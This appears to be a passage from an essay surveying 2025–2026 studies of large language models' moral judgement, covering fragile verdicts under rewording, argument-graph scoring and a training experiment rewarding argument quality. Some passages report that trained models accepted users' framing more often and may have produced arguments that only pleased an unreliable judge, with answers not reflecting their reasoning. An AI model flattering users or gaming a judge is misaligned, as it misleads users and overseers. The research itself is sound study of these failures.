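van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, work on a much larger scale. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B made 129,156 judgements about edited versions of these posts:

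| Change | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different place or time of day | 7.5 |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3 |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8 |
| Moving the instructions to the system message | 22.5 |

The small edits hardly matter, because verdicts changed about as often when the models saw the same post again. The retellings clearly do matter. The last two rows come from a smaller sample of unedited posts. Moving the instructions had almost the same effect as asking for the explanation first, even though it added no new information, so the third row is not proof that explaining first makes a model reconsider. Models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were not much more consistent, and 19.4 per cent of their verdicts changed across formats.

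The most useful comparison is with *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), in which the same team tested the same nine models, but the models had to decide whether to act. In one of three scenarios, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must either intervene or wait for lawyers. The team wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case.

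They also gave each model an overall coherence score. A coherent model keeps its verdict when only the wording changes, and its verdicts shift in only one direction as the stakes rise. It also doesn't decide as if at random, and it takes an option that everyone involved prefers and the rules permit. GPT-5.4 had the best defences but the lowest coherence score, 0.53. Across all nine models, the correlation between the defence and coherence rankings was almost zero. Three scenarios provide only weak evidence about any particular model, but the result is a good reason not to substitute one score for the other.

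Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged more than most of the other models under questioning, but in a scenario about a financial company's data policy, it disclosed the details almost every time. It persisted even after the legal team said that the internal documents contained errors and after the customer asked to read the policy online.

All these findings apply to the versions tested and may not hold for later ones. Even two models from one family can differ greatly. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the smaller of two Gemma models matched the human majority on 50.5 per cent of the utilitarian cases and the larger on 87.9 per cent. A firm that replaces the model behind its mail assistant should therefore repeat the tests. A sensible first step would be to describe the supplier case in several ways and check that the verdict stays the same, because the model might give a good defence of whichever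 verdict the wording happened to produce.

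## Whether better arguments lead to better moral judgement

If a model can defend reporting the supplier and, after a change of wording, defend keeping quiet just as well, both positions may be defensible, but they can't both be right. Argument graphs face the same objection, which needs only a few premises:

1. Whether an argument survives depends on the arguments and attacks in the graph and, when values conflict, on how someone ranks those values.
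2. Nothing in the framework guarantees that the arguments are true or complete, or that the ranking is a good one.
3. So survival shows only that someone can defend a position against the arguments considered, under that ranking.
4. A position can meet this standard and still be wrong.
5. Survival therefore doesn't show that a position is right.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Under Dung's definitions, an argument that is alone in its graph always survives. In a value-based graph, an argument survives for any audience that ranks the argument's value first, unless an attacker shares that value or states a fact. A planter in 1780 who ranked property above liberty could have entered all his neighbours' arguments and found slavery defensible. The people he enslaved had excellent objections, but these would have been missing from the graph because nobody would have asked for them. Even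 if somebody had added their objections based on liberty, those attacks would have failed under the planter's ranking.

The planter's case is also the best evidence for the fourth premise. Few people believe that the planter made no mistake, but anyone who rejects the premise by saying that there is no moral truth beyond what each audience accepts would have to believe it.

Logic has the same limit, since a valid argument with false premises does not prove its conclusion. But logic students are taught this early, whereas terms such as "objectively acceptable" make it easy to assume that an acceptable argument has a true conclusion.

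### Three replies

One reply is to make the procedure impartial, which rules out many bad rankings. A ranking like the impartial one for Hal and Carla would have stopped the planter from putting his own property above other people's liberty. But a procedure can be impartial only among the people it counts, and a planter who denied that enslaved people counted could still have been fair to other planters. Impartial people can also disagree about how to rank different values. Two managers might both be willing to change places with anyone affected and still disagree about whether a small danger justifies breaking a confidence. Impartiality also doesn't supply missing arguments or attacks. When neither Hal nor Carla had money, the impartial ranking implied that Hal should die, largely because one arrow was missing from the graph.

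Another reply connects rightness to justification. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion open to all of them and free of coercion. Scanlon relies instead on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On views like these, a position that survived the right kind of discussion could not be wrong, so the fourth premise would fail for that position.

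No real discussion is quite ideal, so a graph of a real discussion can at most be evidence of how an ideal one would end. Habermas nevertheless wants people to hold real discussions, because someone reasoning alone may misjudge what others need. In the supplier case, the employee who wrote the messages might suggest removing their name before anyone sends the messages to the regulator, a new option that the firm's managers could easily have missed. However, inviting the employee to the discussion might itself expose them.

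Scanlon's test doesn't require the people affected to meet, which makes it easier to apply to children and future generations. But somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. The supplier's managers object to being exposed, and the firm is probably right to dismiss their objection, but this is a moral judgement that no calculation on the graph could have produced.

One reply is to accept the conclusion and argue that accountability requires only that a decision be defensible. People don't expect a judge or a doctor to be infallible, but they do expect reasons and answers to objections. An argument graph suits this because a critic can add an argument and see whether the verdict changes. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, partly because it is the most modest. But it depends on critics who know about the decision and can make the firm listen. It also allows two firms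 to make opposite decisions and both count as accountable, which won't satisfy someone harmed by one of those decisions.

Accountability would be more valuable if having to argue well also made people or machines judge well, because defensible positions would then tend to be right, though not always. Whether arguing well has this effect is an empirical question.

### A tournament of arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small language model from Google, to produce arguments that a judge preferred. They then tested whether the model's moral verdicts improved.

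The training dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, found 185 candidates and translated each into logic as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, which is a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then checked that:

- P and D₁ are consistent;
- P and D₂ are consistent;
- P, D₁ and D₂ are not consistent.

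An agent in such a case can fulfil either duty but not both, so the model could not earn rewards by proposing an easy compromise. The solver passed 156 of the dilemmas.

Suppose that a child is starving and the family has no legal way to get food (P). One duty is to steal bread if a child is starving (D₁), and the other is not to steal bread (D₂). This example passes all three checks, but it would also pass if the family did have a legal way to get food, because D₁ doesn't mention one. So the solver verifies that the duties conflict as written, but they may not conflict in the story. (The instructions to the larger model include a version of this example that fails the second check, because its premise already includes the man stealing the bread.) The solver also can't show which duty outweighs the other, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge.

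Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, which told the model to argue from Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. Care ethics emphasises relationships and people's needs, and social contract theory asks which rules people would agree to. That made 780 prompts. For each one, training went through four steps:

1. The model wrote eight answers.
2. The same model, acting as judge, compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
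3. A statistical method converted the results into a strength *s* for each answer.
4. Training made the stronger answers more likely and the weaker ones less likely.

In the third step, the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*sᵢ*) / (e^(*sᵢ*) + ν e^(*sⱼ*)),

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 40 per cent of the time and they tie 20 per cent of the time. The experimenters subtracted a penalty for answers longer than the others in the group. They then compared each answer's score with the average of the other seven, so an answer that scored 1 when the others averaged 0.2 had an advantage of 0.8.

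The judge considered fifteen aspects of argument quality, including Govier's three conditions, but only its overall preference affected training. The experimenters applied the reward to the visible answer, not to the reasoning that preceded it, and they never rewarded a verdict for being right.

### How good the judge was

To check the judge, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowd workers had already rated for quality. When it chose the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with the workers 78.5 per cent of the time. Agreement was 93.3 per cent where the workers' preference was strongest and 55.0 per cent where they were nearly undecided. The 31B model did only slightly better overall, at 80.4 per cent.

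However, the small judge left a third of the pairs unresolved, usually because its preference changed when the arguments were shown in a different order. It therefore chose the workers' favourite consistently in only about 52 per cent of all pairs, compared with about 72 per cent for the larger model. The claim that the judge rates arguments like human annotators is true only of the pairs it resolved. The workers rated how good the arguments were, not whether their conclusions were true.

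Training made the judge less steady, raising the share of pairs it left unresolved from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent. Its agreement with the workers hardly changed on pairs that it resolved both before and after training.

### Firmer verdicts without better judgement

The table compares the model before and after training. The last two columns show the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, which the experimenters either chose to demonstrate the desired behaviour or picked at random.

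| Measure (%) | Before training | After training | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

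The first row uses 680 unclear dilemmas from MoralChoice, which also supplied the four-phase test. Training more than halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options. The model also called these dilemmas ambiguous slightly more often than before, so the improvement didn't come from overlooking their difficulty.

The next three rows use 1,391 requests for advice from a benchmark called ELEPHANT. To measure siding with the narrator, the test presents a quarrel from each side and counts how often the model supports whoever is telling the story. Two people can both be partly right, but a model that backs every narrator isn't judging the quarrel. Training barely changed how often the model sided with the narrator, and this result is the most convincing in the study because the test requires no answer key. The model did become more consistent when the options changed places,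 but not when the narrator changed, which is a harder and more important test of consistency.

The figures for framing are less certain, partly because the model being tested scored its own answers on this measure. When the 31B model scored the same answers, it rated 54.3 per cent as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6 per cent afterwards. Acceptance rose in both sets of scores, but the levels differ too much for either to mean much.

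The last row reports results on a benchmark of 709 fables, each with five possible morals. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe it as their only benchmark with unambiguous right answers. The right answer is the moral that the fable teaches, which may be a bad one. A reader can know that Aesop sided with the ant and still think the ant should have shared its food. The fall of 3.1 points is therefore clearer evidence of poorer comprehension than of poorer moral judgement.

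After training, the model used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "although" less. Of all the features the experimenters measured, the reward favoured words like "must" most strongly. The experimenters suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premise, which is whatever the user has said. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the model learned to argue from the user's account without asking the first critical question about practical reasoning, which is whether the circumstances are as described.

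### Other versions of the training

Two further runs each changed one part of the design. One replaced the novels with invented dilemmas, and the other applied the reward to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Both kept nearly all of the improvement under reordering and sided with the narrator more often than the main version, by 4.6 and 3.7 points.

The invented dilemmas produced most of the same changes in style at nearly full strength, so the novels didn't cause them. Rewarding the reasoning recovered 2.1 points on the fables, but the model then accepted the user's framing even more often. In the main version, the reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078, and the two had fewer words in common. The answer may therefore not be a reliable account of how the model reached its verdict.

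The worked examples made the model more consistent than the training did, without changing the model itself. The selected examples also made it side with the narrator much less often, but with them it called 32 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 before, and accepted the user's framing far more often. Random examples also made the model more consistent when the options were reordered, but it then accepted the user's framing very often. A firm that tested its mail assistant only by reordering the options would not have detected these problems.

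One small model is enough to refute the claim that rewarding arguments for their quality always improves moral judgement, but not to show how often the claim fails. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't try a larger model or a fixed, stronger judge. No person rated the trained model's arguments, so the training may have produced arguments that merely sounded better to an unreliable judge. In that case, the experiment would be better evidence about the judge than about whether good arguments help. Repeating it with a stronger judge and asking people to rate the final arguments would help separate these explanations.

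### Prompts that ask for moral reasoning

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and tell it how to reason. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, gave twelve open models questions from four datasets. Compared with asking for an answer alone, accuracy rose by:

- 3.6 percentage points when the models had to give reasons first;
- 3.7 points when they had to reason with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values and care ethics;
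- 7.3 points when they had to reason from first principles, starting from basic premises and definitions.

The first two gains are almost the same, so naming values and a moral theory added almost nothing to a plain request for reasons, even though the pairing used was the best-scoring of 32 pairings of a value system with a theory in a preliminary test on two models. The gain from first principles is more impressive, but it didn't occur everywhere: on one dataset, Olmo-32B's score fell from 75.4 to 73.2 per cent.

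In all four datasets, an answer counts as correct if it matches a label. Some labels record people's judgements, while GPT-4 produced those in the largest dataset and people checked them. Agreement with such labels is a sensible test for easy cases, but it can't detect a mistake that the annotators share. If the planter's neighbours had been the annotators, the test would have counted his verdict as correct.

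Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on reasoning written by two much larger models, and its accuracy rose on three of the datasets. The training texts included the larger models' verdicts as well as their reasons, and the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the small model may have improved by learning which answers those datasets favour. The improvement therefore may not contradict the tournament's result, although it appears to.

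Later tests found less benefit. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tried ten kinds of prompt on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. They combined the results of three moral tests into a score from 0, for the worst results in the study, to 1, for the best. A plain prompt and a prompt to reason from first principles both scored 0.85, while a prompt based on values scored 0.69. Structure did help in some cases, such as everyday disputes from Reddit, where DeepSeek did best with the first-principles prompt.

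A prompt with five solved examples and brief reasoning scored highest, at 0.97. Those examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the models may have learned from them how those particular annotators judge. Two longer procedures, in which the model revised its answer or worked through a thought experiment, scored only 0.14. Thomas and colleagues tested one fairly generic version of each, so better versions might do well.

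A prompt's format, rather than its moral content, may also explain a gain in accuracy. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this influence "moral scaffolding". A fair test of a values prompt would compare it with a prompt of the same length and layout that mentions no values.

### Covering the considerations

Zhu and Lazar used philosophers' lists of points to cover as their standard, instead of labels. They also asked why models' ordinary answers had scored so much lower than the lists that models wrote themselves. Part of the reason was that some of the philosophers' criteria combined two points, or required a response to make a point in a particular way. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the benchmark's own guidelines to rewrite 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria to be more general. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

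More general criteria are easier to meet, so some rise in scores was inevitable. The original test was probably too strict in places, since some criteria combined separate points and a good answer could make one without the others. But the revised test hardly distinguishes between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 per cent, and Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model, scored 89.0.

Across 100 cases and eleven models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, so not all of them added moral considerations. This still bears on the second premise of the objection. A model could help an analyst find arguments missing from a graph, which is useful even if the model can't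 determine how much each one matters.

### Models as judges of argument graphs

A model that can supply arguments might also be able to judge which ones survive. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving four models the text of debates without showing which arguments attacked or supported others. The models ranked the arguments by strength, and the researchers compared these rankings with scores calculated from the full graph of attacks and supports.

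The scoring method, called QuAD, gives every argument a number between 0 and 1. In this study, each argument starts at 0.5. Supporters raise the number, and an attacker of strength *v* multiplies it by 1 − *v*. Suppose the supplier case contained only (a), the case for reporting, (d), the doubt about the evidence, and (e), the laboratory report:

- (e) = 0.5, since nothing attacks it
- (d) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
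- (a) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375

The score of (a) would be 0.25 without the laboratory report (e) and 0.5 without the doubt (d). The report therefore restores half of what the doubt took away. Under Dung's definitions it would restore everything, but the people in Rahwan's experiments regained only part of their confidence, as in this scoring.

With a plain prompt, the models' rankings barely matched the calculated ones. The average correlation was 0.11 on a set of online debates, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adding three worked examples with detailed reasoning to the prompt raised it to 0.46. The rankings matched less well in longer debates. Shuffling the arguments, without changing which attacked or supported which, reduced Llama 3's correlation with the worked examples prompt from 0.45 to 0.34, so the models were apparently using the order of the conversation as a clue. The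 models tested were from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Newer ones may do better.

A model that disagrees with QuAD isn't necessarily wrong. QuAD starts every argument at 0.5, so it treats a silly argument and a sound one alike until something attacks or supports them. A model that ranked the silly one lower would get a lower score. Comparing models with people avoids this problem, but agreement is again only moderate. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the highest correlation between models' rankings of argument quality and people's ranged from 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure.

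A program can also do the calculation for the model. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested several ways of combining the two on more than 2,000 questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions. An earlier method, which has a model generate arguments for and against a claim and then scores them, was right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for asking the model directly. Their own method, which builds the arguments around the actual speakers, reached 78.4 per cent. Much of this advantage came from starting with a second model's guess at the answer, as accuracy was 74.8 per cent with a neutral starting point. The calculation still seemed to help, because a model that read the same graph of arguments and decided the answer itself was right only 75.1 per cent of the time.

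The correct answers were outcomes, such as which side won a debate or a US Supreme Court case. In one debate about whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sports, the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and the side against lost 4, so the correct answer was that the side in favour won. A program that predicts this result has learned something about what persuades an audience, but not whether athletes should take drugs.

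Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking, where the correct answer doesn't depend on an audience. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the report beneath it said that vomiting had caused the tear. A model rated the report as more credible, so the report attacked the headline, and the grounded extension included the report and excluded the headline. With this information, the model correctly answered no. On three datasets, using the grounded extension whenever it excluded some evidence improved accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The gains were small partly because, with ten items of evidence per question, the extension excluded nothing in 73 to 94 per cent of cases. The mail assistant could use the same method when two laboratories disagree about the supplier's parts, if it has a good reason to trust one more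 than the other.
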